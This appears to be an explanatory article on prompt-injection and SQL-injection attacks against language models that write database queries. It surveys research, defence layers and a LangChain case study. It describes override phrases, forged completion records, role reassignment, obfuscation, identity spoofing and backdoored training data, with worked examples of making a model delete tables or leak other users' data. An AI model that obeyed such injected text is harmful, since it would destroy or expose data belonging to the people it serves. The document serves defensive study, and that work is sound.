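# Combined prompt-injection and SQL-injection attacks on language models that query databases

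## How a question becomes a database query, and where attacks enter

In a Text-to-SQL pipeline, a language model turns a question into a database query, software runs the query, and the model reports the result. This lets people who don't know a query language ask about sales, stock or bookings in ordinary English. Several large vendors sell this capability. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Databricks Genie, Snowflake Cortex and BigQuery.

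In such a pipeline, the model turns English into a command and the database executes it. An attacker can try to manipulate either. SQL injection is input that a database executes as part of a command instead of treating as a value. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as an instruction. A composed attack combines the two, or adds other techniques to one of them, such as wording that a filter does not recognise. Developers have had a reliable remedy for SQL injection for many years, but it is much less effective when a model writes the query.

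### A small shop database

SQL (Structured Query Language) is the language in which programs send commands to most databases that hold their data in tables. A table has named columns and any number of rows. Suppose a small shop sells teapots and cups and keeps three tables:

| Table | Columns | A sample row |
|---|---|---|
| `products` | id, name, price, stock | 7, Blue teapot, 18.00, 4 |
| `customers` | id, name, email | 31, O'Brien, obrien@example.com |
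| `reviews` | id, product_id, customer_id, text | 112, 7, 31, "Pours well. The lid is loose." |

The list of tables and columns is the database's schema. A read statement fetches data and leaves it unchanged. This one fetches the name and price of everything in stock:

```sql
SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE stock > 0;
```

A write statement changes the data. It may add a row (`INSERT`), alter one (`UPDATE`) or remove one (`DELETE`), and a `DROP` statement removes a whole table. To lower the price of the blue teapot, the owner's software would send:

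```sql
UPDATE products SET price = 15.00 WHERE id = 7;
```

Every program sends its statements under a database account, and the account's permissions determine which tables the program may read and whether it may write. The shop's staff enter the products and prices, but anyone can post the text in `reviews`.

### From question to answer

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens in LangChain to a question such as "Which products under £20 are in stock?" LangChain is a software library that connects language models to databases and other programs.

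The software first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. It takes a fixed template and fills in the gaps. The template begins with general instructions (write correct SQL for this type of database, fetch only the columns needed, keep the number of rows small), then comes the schema, and the user's question stands at the very end. The template also sets out a script of four labelled lines, for the question, the SQL query, the SQL result and the answer. Since the prompt breaks off after the question, the likeliest continuation is a query:

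```sql
SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE price < 20 AND stock > 0;
```

If left to run, the model would continue the script and invent a result and an answer, so LangChain stops it as soon as it starts the result line. LangChain then extracts the query from the model's output, runs it on the database, pastes the returned rows into the prompt after the result label, and calls the model again. Only the answer line is now empty, and the model fills it with a sentence about the blue teapot.

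The developer's instructions, the database schema, the user's question and the returned rows all end up in one piece of text that the model reads. If a query fetches reviews, a stranger's words reach the model in the same form as the developer's instructions. No one reads the query before it runs unless the developer adds a step for that. LangChain's developer tutorial *Build a Question/Answering system over SQL data* calls execution the "most dangerous part" of building one and shows how to pause for a person's approval first.

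The procedure described so far is a chain, which runs one query per question. According to the tutorial, its example chain will run a query even if the user types "hello". An agent chooses its own sequence of queries and tool calls, and can run as many as it needs. In LangChain's current tutorial, the agent fetches the list of tables, decides which are relevant, fetches their schemas, writes a query, has a model check it for common mistakes and runs it. If the database returns an error, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times under the tutorial's instructions.

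An agent gives an attacker more opportunities than a chain does, because text in a fetched row can influence the agent's next query. In a chain, the only query has already run by then, so the text can distort only the answer. Such text may even reach the model before the agent has written any query, because one of the tools in LangChain's older tutorial returns a few sample rows of each table along with its schema. Wang and colleagues add two problems that grow with the number of steps. A series of individually legitimate queries can together disclose information that no single query would, and as intermediate results accumulate in the prompt, the model may stop following a restriction it followed earlier in the session.

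### Classic SQL injection and parameterised queries

SQL injection is much older than language models. Suppose the shop's website has a page where staff type a customer's name to find an email address. The programmer builds the query by joining three pieces of text: the opening `SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = '`, whatever the user typed, and a closing quotation mark. This works for most names but fails for O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the value early. The database then tries to read the remaining letters as SQL and reports an error because they aren't valid.

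An attacker does deliberately what O'Brien did by accident, typing text that closes the value, and then continues with valid SQL. The database executes the added SQL with all the permissions of the website's account. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, traces the flaw to inserting user input directly into query text.

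The first remedy on OWASP's list is the parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement. The programmer writes the whole command in advance and leaves a numbered gap for the value:

```sql
SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = $1;
```

This is safe because the command's structure is fixed before the value arrives. According to the manual page for the *PREPARE* command in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the server parses and analyses the statement when the program prepares it. The program supplies the value later, when it executes the statement, so the server can only treat whatever fills the gap as a name to look up. If an attacker fills it with SQL, the database searches for a customer whose name is that text and finds nobody.

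A placeholder in a parameterized query can hold only a value, not a table name, column name or sort order. OWASP advises programmers to take those from the program's own code, or at least to check the user's input against a short list of permitted names. It considers letting user input select the table a symptom of poor design.

### When the model writes the whole command

A Text-to-SQL pipeline is designed to do what OWASP warns against. The model picks the tables, columns and conditions based on what the user typed, so there is no prewritten command with a placeholder for the untrusted input.

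A developer could have the model write a statement with a placeholder and supply the value separately, which would fix the problem with O'Brien's apostrophe. But a model that had read the attacker's text would still write the rest of the statement. An attacker who wants every customer's email address can ask for them in plain English, without smuggling in a quotation mark. The model translates the request into a well-formed `SELECT` statement, and the database runs it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe the model as a "mediation layer". In their analysis, the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating a new flaw.

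*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, still recommends parameterised queries against SQL injection in these pipelines, along with read-only execution and output validation. Parameterised queries make sense in a narrower design, where programmers write a few dozen fixed queries and the model only chooses among them and supplies the values. An attacker could then influence the choice but could not introduce a new command. However, the shop would lose the ability to ask open-ended questions, which is usually the reason for installing a model. For a pipeline that answers such questions, only the survey's advice on read-only execution and validation still applies.

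### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The attacker does not need to break the syntax of a query, only to influence the model. Prompt injection is direct if the attacker types the text into the pipeline. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian credit the first demonstration to Perez and Ribeiro, who showed that an instruction to disregard the earlier prompt could override the developer's instructions. Prompt injection is indirect if the text is in content that the model reads while doing its work, which Greshake and colleagues explored in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* points out that the text need not be visible to a person, as long as the model processes it.

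In the shop, indirect injection could begin with a product review. Someone posts two ordinary sentences about a teapot, then adds a third instructing any model that reads the review to report the teapot as sold out. The database correctly stores the sentence as a value, and would do the same with a parameterised query. Weeks later, a member of staff asks the pipeline for a summary of recent reviews. The software pastes the rows into the prompt, and the model may follow the instruction. This is stored prompt injection, in which the text sits in a database field until a model reads it.

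The attacker in this example never used the pipeline, and an unwitting user triggered the attack. Wang and colleagues include two adversaries in their threat model, an internal user who types prompts and an outside contributor whose data the organisation takes in. Most of the attacks they study need no cooperation between the two. Attackers can also hide text in places that few people look at, such as schema comments.

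### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argues that, despite the shared name, prompt injection is a different problem and we should not expect a similar fix. He acknowledges that in both attacks data ends up working as an instruction. In his example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it.

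Despite their resemblance, SQL injection and prompt injection differ in how the interpreter processes its input. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can keep them separate. A language model processes its prompt as tokens, short pieces of text, and predicts the next token from all those before it. It handles the developer's rules and the applicant's CV by the same operation. Current countermeasures include detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, and marking which parts of the prompt are data. David C regards all of them as attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

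He instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but he argues that a model is "inherently confusable". Its designers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what those attacks can achieve, chiefly through safeguards that are not themselves language models. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have picked the wrong use for a model. He is particularly wary of blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase them.

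This argument is based on how models work, with no experiment behind it, and is worded cautiously, with phrases such as "very possible" and "a good chance". Someone who disagreed would have to believe that training can eventually make a learned distinction as dependable as an enforced one. David C grants that marking data and similar methods make injection harder, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, so a lower success rate mainly means they need more attempts. The argument also covers only the model. In a Text-to-SQL pipeline, the database behind the model still separates reading from writing and one account from another, whatever query the model writes.

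The urgency of the problem is less clear. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves, and he fears this could happen again. OWASP's 2026 list of risks in language-model applications ranks prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that recorded incidents are still fairly few.

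Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments, which usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's stated condition for success. Pedro and colleagues ran each of their attacks 30 times, because a model's output can vary slightly even at the setting that minimises randomness. The condition for success matters as much as the percentage. In one study, success may mean that the model wrote a forbidden statement, and in another, that the database executed it. A pipeline that blocks such statements between the model and the database could do badly by the first measure and well by the second.

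### The six layers of defence

A layer is one point of defence in the pipeline. There are six, and they differ in what information reaches them:

| Layer | What it works on | What it has no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The question as the user typed it | The SQL, and any text stored in the database |
| The model's instructions | Rules in the prompt, beside the schema, the question and the fetched rows | Any means of enforcing the rules |
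| Detector | Text bound for the model, including fetched rows if the developer routes them through it | The statement that the model will write |
| Check on the generated SQL | The finished statement | Who wanted the statement, and why |
| Database permissions | The statement and the account that submits it | The person behind a shared account |
| Check on results | The returned rows or the final answer | Any way to undo a write |

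An input filter typically applies fixed rules to the question. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), a design for chatbots that look up documents before they answer, input screening happens before any retrieval. In the shop's pipeline, a filter in that position would miss the planted review because it checks only the user's message.

A detector judges whether a text contains an injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes detectors, some of which are language models themselves, from changes to the prompt that are meant to make the main model more resistant. A developer can run a detector on fetched rows as well as on questions, and it may then catch the review. Detection is harder when a question contains nothing odd. The shop's owner might type "List all customers' email addresses"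 as part of routine work, while a visitor to the website could type the same words to steal the addresses.

The check on the generated SQL applies however the attacker worded the input. *DRL* (2026), a design for software that sits between model and database, rejects every statement that does not begin with `SELECT` or `WITH`. LangChain's current agent tutorial includes a comparable check in code as well as the read-only rule in its prompt, and warns that its database tools are for demonstration only. Neither check would stop the theft of the email addresses, which takes a single well-formed `SELECT`. *DRL* explicitly leaves that case to the database's permissions.

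The database enforces permissions no matter what query the model writes. *SQL Query Engine* (2026), another pipeline design, opens its database connection in read-only mode and describes this as "strictly more reliable than prompt-based guardrails alone". But permissions apply to a whole account, so they can't distinguish between people who share it. Wang and colleagues warn about pipelines that connect through one shared account with broader rights than the person asking. If the shop's public assistant used the owner's account, the database would let a visitor read anything the owner may read.

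The last layer checks results. The check in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* searches the model's output for signs that an attack has succeeded, regardless of how the injection arrived. Simpler limits also help. *SQL Query Engine* returns at most 50 rows by default to save memory, which would also slow down anyone copying the customer table. However, if the statement was a write, the data has already changed before the result can be checked.

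## The kinds of attack and the ways they are combined

Attacks on a Text-to-SQL pipeline use four techniques that target different parts of it. An instruction override interferes with how the model prioritizes instructions, and a completion-style prompt exploits its tendency to continue a pattern. Obfuscation targets the filter, and SQL injection targets the database. Attackers often combine several of these techniques. Researchers don't always use the same names for them, so a result for "completion attacks" in one paper may have little relevance to what another paper calls completion attacks.

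### Instruction override

An instruction override is a prompt that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Some papers call it an "ignore attack" or "context ignoring". A visitor to the shop's website might tell the assistant that its rule about discussing only products no longer applies, and then ask about customers. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* attributes the success of such prompts to models' tendency to put recent or authoritative-sounding instructions ahead of the developer's.

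Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied two goals of prompt injection, goal hijacking and prompt leaking, on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. In goal hijacking, the attacker tries to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its job, and in prompt leaking, the attacker tries to make it print the developer's instructions (*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, 2023). Leaking is a particular concern in a Text-to-SQL pipeline because the schema in the prompt would tell the attacker which tables to ask for. Perez and Ribeiro also pointed out that an attacker could keep trying variations until one worked, because GPT-3's output varied from one attempt to the next.

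The technique is a little older than Perez and Ribeiro's paper. In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) credit the discovery of prompt injection to their employer, Preamble, which reported it to OpenAI in 2022. They date the discovery to May of that year and cite a paper that Branch and colleagues released in September, two months before Perez and Ribeiro's. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), a set of tests for agents, also credits Branch and colleagues, along with the software developer Simon Willison and others.

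### Completion-style prompts

LangChain's four-line script relies on the model to continue the layout of its prompt, and an attacker can exploit the same tendency. If the question already has an answer beneath it, the model will most likely continue with a new question or task, so the attacker supplies an answer and adds a task of their own. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an example in which a recruiter asks a model to assess a CV. The applicant has ended the CV with a fake assessment, formatted like one of the model's replies, and an instruction to name this applicant as the best candidate. In one variant, the final instruction is worded as an override. In another, the attacker invents several rounds of instruction and reply before making the real request.

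*Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) points out that a forged reply is a fairly weak attack if the attacker has to guess the application's labels, but is much harder to defend against if the attacker knows the whole conversation template. LangChain's code is public, so anyone can look up the labels in its script.

A completion-style prompt can imitate a finished answer, but it can also stop mid-sentence. A visitor might type "The customer who complained about the lid is called" and leave the model to supply the name. Neither version has to mention earlier instructions, so a filter that looks for override phrases would find nothing.

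*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* credits the fake-answer technique to Willison (2023). Chen and colleagues covered completion attacks in *StruQ* (2024), which proposes a defence against prompt injection.

### Obfuscation

Obfuscation rewords or encodes a request so that a filter does not recognise it but the model or database still does. *When Prompts Become Payloads* (Motlagh, Hajizadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of SQL injection through language models, divides obfuscation into two levels. At the character level, the attacker changes the text, for instance by converting it into an encoding that the model can read. At the context level, the words stay readable, but the attacker wraps the request in unclear sentences that hide its purpose.

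Simple rewording can be enough to get past a word filter. Suppose the shop's filter rejects any question containing the word "email". If a visitor instead asks how to reach each customer online, the question will pass the filter, and the model will probably still choose the `email` column. A list of forbidden words becomes less effective as models get better at understanding loosely worded questions.

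Obfuscation is a way to disguise a request, so it rarely occurs alone. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks. They found obfuscation in 252 templates, and it was the only kind of manipulation in just four of those.

### SQL injection through a model

Motlagh and colleagues list the forms of SQL injection that Nagpal and colleagues catalogued in 2017. An attacker may add a condition that is always true, so that a login check passes for anyone. A union attaches the results of a second query to those of the first, and a "piggy-backed" query adds a second command. In other forms, the attacker receives no data directly but infers information from error messages or the database's response time.

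When a model writes the query, an attacker can get such a command to the database in two ways. The first is to type the SQL and hope that the model copies it, but this puts SQL keywords in the question, where an input filter may catch them. The second is to describe the result in English, for instance by asking for the product list with the customer list attached, and let the model write the union. The keywords then appear only in the generated statement, which an input filter never receives.

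### A notation for combined attacks

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) puts several of these techniques into one notation and measures whether combining them helps the attacker. It assumes that an application gives the model an instruction followed by some data. The attacker can change only the data, and wants the model to do a different task. In the shop, the instruction might be to summarise a review, and the review's author might want the model to report the teapot as sold out.

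The symbol ⊕ joins two pieces of text. The original data is xᵗ, here the genuine part of the review. The attacker's instruction is sᵉ, and xᵉ is any data that the instruction needs. The attacks differ only in what comes between the genuine data and the attacker's instruction. This can be nothing, a special character such as a line break (c), a sentence telling the model to ignore its task (i), or a fake response (r).

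| Attack | Data that the model receives | Average score on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | xᵗ ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | 0.62 |
| Escape characters | xᵗ ⊕ c ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | 0.66 |
| Context ignoring | xᵗ ⊕ i ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | 0.65 |
| Fake completion | xᵗ ⊕ r ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | 0.70 |
| Combined | xᵗ ⊕ c ⊕ r ⊕ c ⊕ i ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | Higher than the other four |

The researchers used each of seven language tasks, such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation, both as the application's task and as the attacker's. This gave 49 pairings, and they ran 100 randomly chosen examples of each. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model performed the attacker's task. It differs slightly from an attack success rate, because a model that follows the attacker's instruction but does the task badly gets a lower score.

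The combined attack scored highest on almost every pairing with both GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and it averaged 0.62 across all ten models tested. However, the naive attack, which uses no trick, already scored 0.62 on GPT-4, and the best single technique raised that by only 0.08. Most of the effect came from the model's tendency to follow an instruction wherever one appeared in its input. Sending GPT-4 the application's instruction and the data as separate messages with different roles did not prevent the attacks.

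Liu and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and score. Ten models is a small sample, but Perez and Ribeiro had reported the same tendency. None of the ten defences tested was sufficient. One defence had a model paraphrase the data before processing it, which was meant to break up the attacker's sequence of pieces.

These results are from 2023, and developers have since trained models specifically to resist such prompts. None of the seven tasks involved a database. The notation still describes a direct attack on a Text-to-SQL pipeline if we treat the template and schema as the instruction and the user's question as the data, but it has no symbol for what a database does after the model's response.

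### Five categories for Text-to-SQL attacks

Motlagh and colleagues, who work mainly at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, built a dataset specifically of attacks on database applications. They sort its prompts into five categories, and they trace obfuscation, ignore and completion attacks to Chen and colleagues' *StruQ*. Their paper prints one sample for each category:

| Category | What the category is meant to contain | What the sample contains |
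|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL injection | SQL typed in place of a question | A query on user accounts with a condition that is always true |
| Obfuscation | Encoded, reworded or deliberately unclear requests | An English request for table names that rules out two SQL keywords |
| Ignore | Instructions to disregard earlier instructions | A demand to override all filters and show the command that deletes a database |
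| Completion | Prompts that exploit the model's habit of continuing text | A fragment of SQL that would make the database read a file from its server |
| Combination | Several of these techniques, joined with SQL injection | An English request for flight details together with the server's network details |

The completion category is the least clear. The paper uses the name for three things. In the first, the model fills in words missing from a sentence. In the second, the attack Liu and colleagues measured, the attacker adds a fake ending so that the model treats the task as finished. The third, the "partial prompt", makes it hard for the model to tell where the user's input ends. The sample fits none of these. It has no gap to fill and no fabricated answer, and it would fit equally well under direct SQL injection.

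The sample for the combination category is also odd. It asks in plain English for data the user is allowed to see and data the user is not allowed to see, and the model would have to write a SQL union to return both. The prompt contains no override, fake answer or encoding, so it combines an ordinary question with a SQL injection rather than combining several prompt-injection tricks.

One sample per category is not enough to tell what the other prompts contain. Their contents matter because the filters that Motlagh and colleagues tested scored very differently from one category to the next. If most of the completion prompts are SQL fragments, a high score in that category shows that a filter recognises SQL, but is weak evidence that it would notice a forged reply.

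### Three meanings of "composed"

Researchers use words such as "combined" and "composed" for three kinds of attack. The first joins several techniques in one prompt, as in Liu and colleagues' combined attack. The second passes through two interpreters, so that text which influences the model ends up as a command that the database executes. The third is a sequence of steps, each harmless on its own.

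A series of harmless-looking questions could reveal who wrote a review, even if the shop published reviews without names and let its assistant give out counts but no personal details. A visitor asks how many customers have reviewed the blue teapot, and the answer is one. The visitor then asks how many customers called O'Brien have reviewed it, and the answer is again one. Both answers comply with the rule, but together they show that the reviewer is called O'Brien.

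These attacks are hard to detect at different layers. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* describes prompts that combine several techniques as harder to detect, although each added technique also gives a filter another phrase to match. An attack that passes through two interpreters may leave nothing suspicious in the question. A check on the generated SQL would approve both of the visitor's queries about the teapot, because each is acceptable by itself. To catch the sequence, the check would need a record of the visitor's earlier questions.

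Three recent classification schemes each deal mainly with one of these meanings. A fourth, by Wang and colleagues, classifies attacks on data agents by goal, tactic and technique.

### Several techniques in one prompt: PIAtlas

In their classification, PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis identify six parts of a text that an attacker could change while still making the same request. The table gives the share of attack texts in which they found each kind of change. The benchmark figures come from the 4,663 templates mentioned above. The competition figures come from a random sample of 4,000 entries in LLMail-Inject, in which people tried to manipulate a simulated email assistant protected by working defences.

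| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction, for example by adding an override | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example with a fake reply or tool result | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as a claim of authority | 29% | 67% |
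| Scenario framing | The situation or role in which the model acts | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8% | 12% |

The median benchmark template combines two attack classes, and 77% of the templates use only one or two. Damianakis and Psounis also examined thirteen disclosed incidents and found none that needed more than three. Combining classes is therefore normal, but attackers do not seem to need many at once.

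The competition entries contain far more obfuscation and spoofing than the benchmarks do, which suggests that people facing a live defence put more effort into disguise. This is a good reason to doubt a filter tested only on a standard benchmark. However, the percentages count attempts whether or not they succeeded, and only about 2% of the distinct entries in LLMail-Inject and one other competition achieved their goal. A language model labelled the records. The first author labelled 300 of them himself, and his labels agreed closely with the model's. Because he had designed the classes, this is weaker support than agreement with an outsider would be.

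PIAtlas separates two kinds of attack that many papers call completion attacks. Its rules class a forged earlier reply from the assistant as structural spoofing, and an attempt to dictate what the assistant says next, such as an unfinished sentence for it to complete, as output coercion. The SQL fragment in Motlagh and colleagues' completion category would probably count as obfuscation, because PIAtlas puts instructions written as data or code in that class.

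Damianakis and Psounis compared the six classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes to test whether six were enough, and found no category that required a seventh. Nearly half of those categories describe something other than how an attacker builds the text, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. PIAtlas deliberately leaves both out. It therefore classifies an English request for every customer's email address as a plain command, its simplest construction, however much damage the resulting query does.

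### From the model to the database: hybrid threats

McHugh and colleagues pay more attention to that damage. They classify attacks by how the text reaches the model, what payload it carries and how the attack spreads. One kind of payload, the "hybrid threat", combines prompt injection with a conventional attack on software. Their examples include SQL injection through prompts and cross-site scripting, in which a website runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. In this case, the injected prompt causes the model to write that code.

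Their SQL example is a prompt that overrides the model's instructions, tells it to act as a database administrator and asks for all active payment accounts. The model responds with an ordinary `SELECT` statement. They point out that parameterised queries don't help against this. The attack is SQL injection only in a loose sense, because no input escapes from a value into the query's SQL code.

The scheme sorts attacks in three separate ways, so the shop's planted review can belong to more than one category. The review reaches the model indirectly, through a database. If it led an agent to write a harmful query, it would also have a hybrid payload.

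The evidence for the scheme's broader claims is thin. McHugh and colleagues write that hybrid attacks can systematically evade traditional security controls, but acknowledge that few studies measure how often such attacks succeed in practice. They work through published cases and do not report success rates of their own. Preamble also holds a patent on some of the defences they recommend.

### Attacks in several parts: nine dimensions

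*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies an indirect injection together with the user's task and the system that processes it, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another. The scheme has nine dimensions with two categories each. Those that concern the text include whether it comes from a source the system trusts, whether the user can see it, whether a person could understand it without decoding, and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Those that concern the injection's purpose include whether it alters the agent's memory or settings, whether it relates to the topic of the user's task, whether it changes the agent's actions or only the content, and whether the user's task still gets done.

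The remaining dimension, fragmentation, covers attacks spread over several inputs. In one case, the coding agent Devin visited a web page with instructions to start a local web server for the agent's files and then open a second page, which had instructions to make that server reachable from the internet. A detector that inspects each page separately could miss the danger, because it arises only when the agent follows the instructions from both pages.

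Devin combined the parts itself while working for a user who knew nothing of the attack, whereas the visitor who asks two questions about the teapot collects harmless answers and combines them outside the system. In the shop, someone could plant half an instruction in one review and the rest in another, then wait for a query that fetched both.

Chang and colleagues then examined how well existing benchmarks cover their scheme. Nine dimensions with two categories each give 512 possible profiles, too many to check, so they checked pairs of categories. Of the 144 possible pairs, 19 appeared in none of the nine benchmarks. Most of the missing pairs involved the less common properties, such as attacks in several parts or attacks that alter an agent's memory. A defence may therefore have been tested against each property in a missing pair, but never against both together.

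### Generating the missing tests

Chang and colleagues tested whether a different mix of properties would change the results. They took 40 attack cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do office tasks, and had a language model rewrite them. Each rewritten attack had to wait for a condition, stay on the topic of the user's task, and change only the content of the agent's work, not which actions the agent took. A review that made the shop's assistant report the teapot as sold out, but only when someone asked about teapots, would have all three properties.

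Without added defences, GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, resisted all 40 original attacks and completed all 40 user tasks, but seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. Eight succeeded against MELON, a defence that compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's real task. An injection that waits for a condition can stay inactive during this comparison. A small detection model and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions, each let three attacks through. CaMeL, which separates planning from the processing of untrusted data, let one through, but the agent then completed only 27.5% of its tasks.

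The result shows that a model with a perfect score on a standard set can still be vulnerable to slightly different attacks. It is less clear that the missing combinations caused the failures. The researchers chose the three properties because AgentDojo could accommodate them without changes, and they do not claim that the properties were among the 19 gaps. They also picked the model partly for its perfect score on the original cases, so the attack success rate could only stay at zero or rise. Across the 40 cases, the results with MELON and with no defence differ by only one attack.

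### When the attack is in the training data

An attacker can also compromise a Text-to-SQL model before it is used, by tampering with its training data. Lin and colleagues (2025) examined these backdoor attacks. The attacker adds examples that pair a harmful query with a question containing a trigger, such as an unusual word. The trained model answers ordinary questions correctly and writes the harmful query only when the trigger appears.

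Researchers disagree on whether poisoning training data counts as prompt injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* includes it as injection through the supply chain. Liu and colleagues exclude it by assuming that nobody has tampered with the model. Excluding it fits the usual definition better, since a trigger need not contain an instruction.

A question with a trigger may contain no override, forged reply or SQL, so an input filter or detector has little to detect. Clear rules in the prompt may not help either, because the model learned the harmful response during training. But the model still has to send a statement to the database, so checks on the generated SQL and limits on the account's permissions apply as usual.

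## The LangChain study: when the prompt is the only safeguard

Pedro and colleagues studied what happens when prompt instructions are the database's only protection, with no check on the generated SQL or limit on the account's permissions. They released their work as a preprint in 2023 and describe it as the first study of prompt injection that produces harmful SQL. A revised version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) and adds tests on existing applications.

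### The job site

The researchers built a small website for job adverts with a chatbot. Its database had one table for users, with their email addresses and phone numbers, and one for job postings. Anyone could post a job with a free-text description. The chatbot ran on LangChain 0.0.189 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and its database account could access every table and run any type of statement. Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that this is naive, but it let them measure how well the model could protect the database by itself.

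The attacker had only a web browser, and could either question the chatbot or fill in the site's ordinary forms. The researchers tried many attacks and chose seven to report. They ran each one 30 times, on both a chain and an agent where possible.

| Label | Attack | Extra rules in the prompt | Success on the chain | Success on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.1 | Delete a table | No | 100% | 100% |
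| U.2 | Change a record | No | 100% | 100% |
| U.3 | Copy out a whole table | No | 100% | 100% |
| RD.1 | Change data despite a ban | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| RD.2 | Read another user's data despite a ban | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| RI.1 | Falsify an answer through a planted job description | Yes | 100% | 60% |
| RI.2 | Change a record through a planted job description | Yes | Not possible | 100% |

These percentages are for attacks that the researchers had already made to work. They show that the attacks were repeatable, but not how often an attacker's first attempt would succeed. The ICSE version has the same success rates, from 20 runs each on LangChain 0.1.0. The researchers also reproduced the attacks on LlamaIndex, a library whose SQL-generating code closely resembles LangChain's.

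The first three attacks needed no trick, because LangChain's standard prompt had no rule against them. For U.1, the attacker typed the SQL command to delete the `users` table, and the model copied it into its query. The other two were plain-English requests, one to change the phone number on someone's record and one to show the contents of the `users` table. An outsider would first have to learn the table names, but Pedro and colleagues found that neither library stops the model from describing the schema to anyone who asks.

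### A ban on changes and a forged record of success

The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt to write only `SELECT` statements and to put "REFUSE" in place of the query if anyone asked the model to change data. They tested this rule with a plain instruction override followed by a request to delete the `users` table, and the model wrote "REFUSE".

The prompt that got the model to break the rule had more parts. It opened with an override, gave the model a new role without restrictions, and claimed that the model had permission to delete tables. The request followed, and then a forged record of it succeeding. The record used LangChain's own labels and contained a query, an empty result and an answer confirming the deletion. The prompt then repeated the request word for word. This time the model wrote the forbidden query in every run.

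The forged record worked because LangChain relies on the model to continue its script after a question. Normally the model has only the instructions and the schema to work from. Here it also had an example directly above, in the right layout and for the identical question, so the most likely continuation was the same query. Pedro and colleagues found that the model consistently reproduced the forged query and answer as long as the user's question exactly matched the forged one. They concluded that the preceding text and the structure of the prompt strongly influence what the model does, even when an explicit rule forbids it.

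The attack therefore combined an override, which only contradicts the developer's rule, with a completion-style prompt that imitates a finished answer. The fake answer makes it look as if the model has already broken the rule without any objection.

It is less clear how much each part contributed. The prompt that failed also lacked the new role and the claim of permission, so the forged record was not the only difference between the two prompts. The researchers say they added the record to improve their success rate, which suggests that the other parts sometimes worked without it. They give no separate figures, and their shorter description in the ICSE version mentions only the override and the new role. They also did not test the forged record without the override. That test would have been useful because an input filter can easily look for override phrases, but a forged record can consist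 entirely of ordinary-looking queries and answers.

### A limit on what each user may read

For the next attack, the website inserted the logged-in user's ID into the prompt. The researchers instructed the model to return only that user's data and not to let anyone change the ID through a question.

This worked against a simple attempt. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query with both IDs in its condition:

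```sql
SELECT email FROM users WHERE user_id = 2 AND user_id = 1;
```

No row can have two IDs, so the database returned nothing. The attacker then claimed to be user 2 and asked for "my" email address. The model dropped the condition for user 1 from the query, and the database returned user 2's address.

The website had verified the user's identity with a password, but the model could identify the user only from the text it was given. A sentence from the developer gave the user's ID, and a later one from the attacker gave a different ID. The model used the later ID, although the developer's rule had prohibited this change. The researchers suggest that a longer prompt with examples of attacks might resist them better, but they know of no way to write one that is provably secure against every input.

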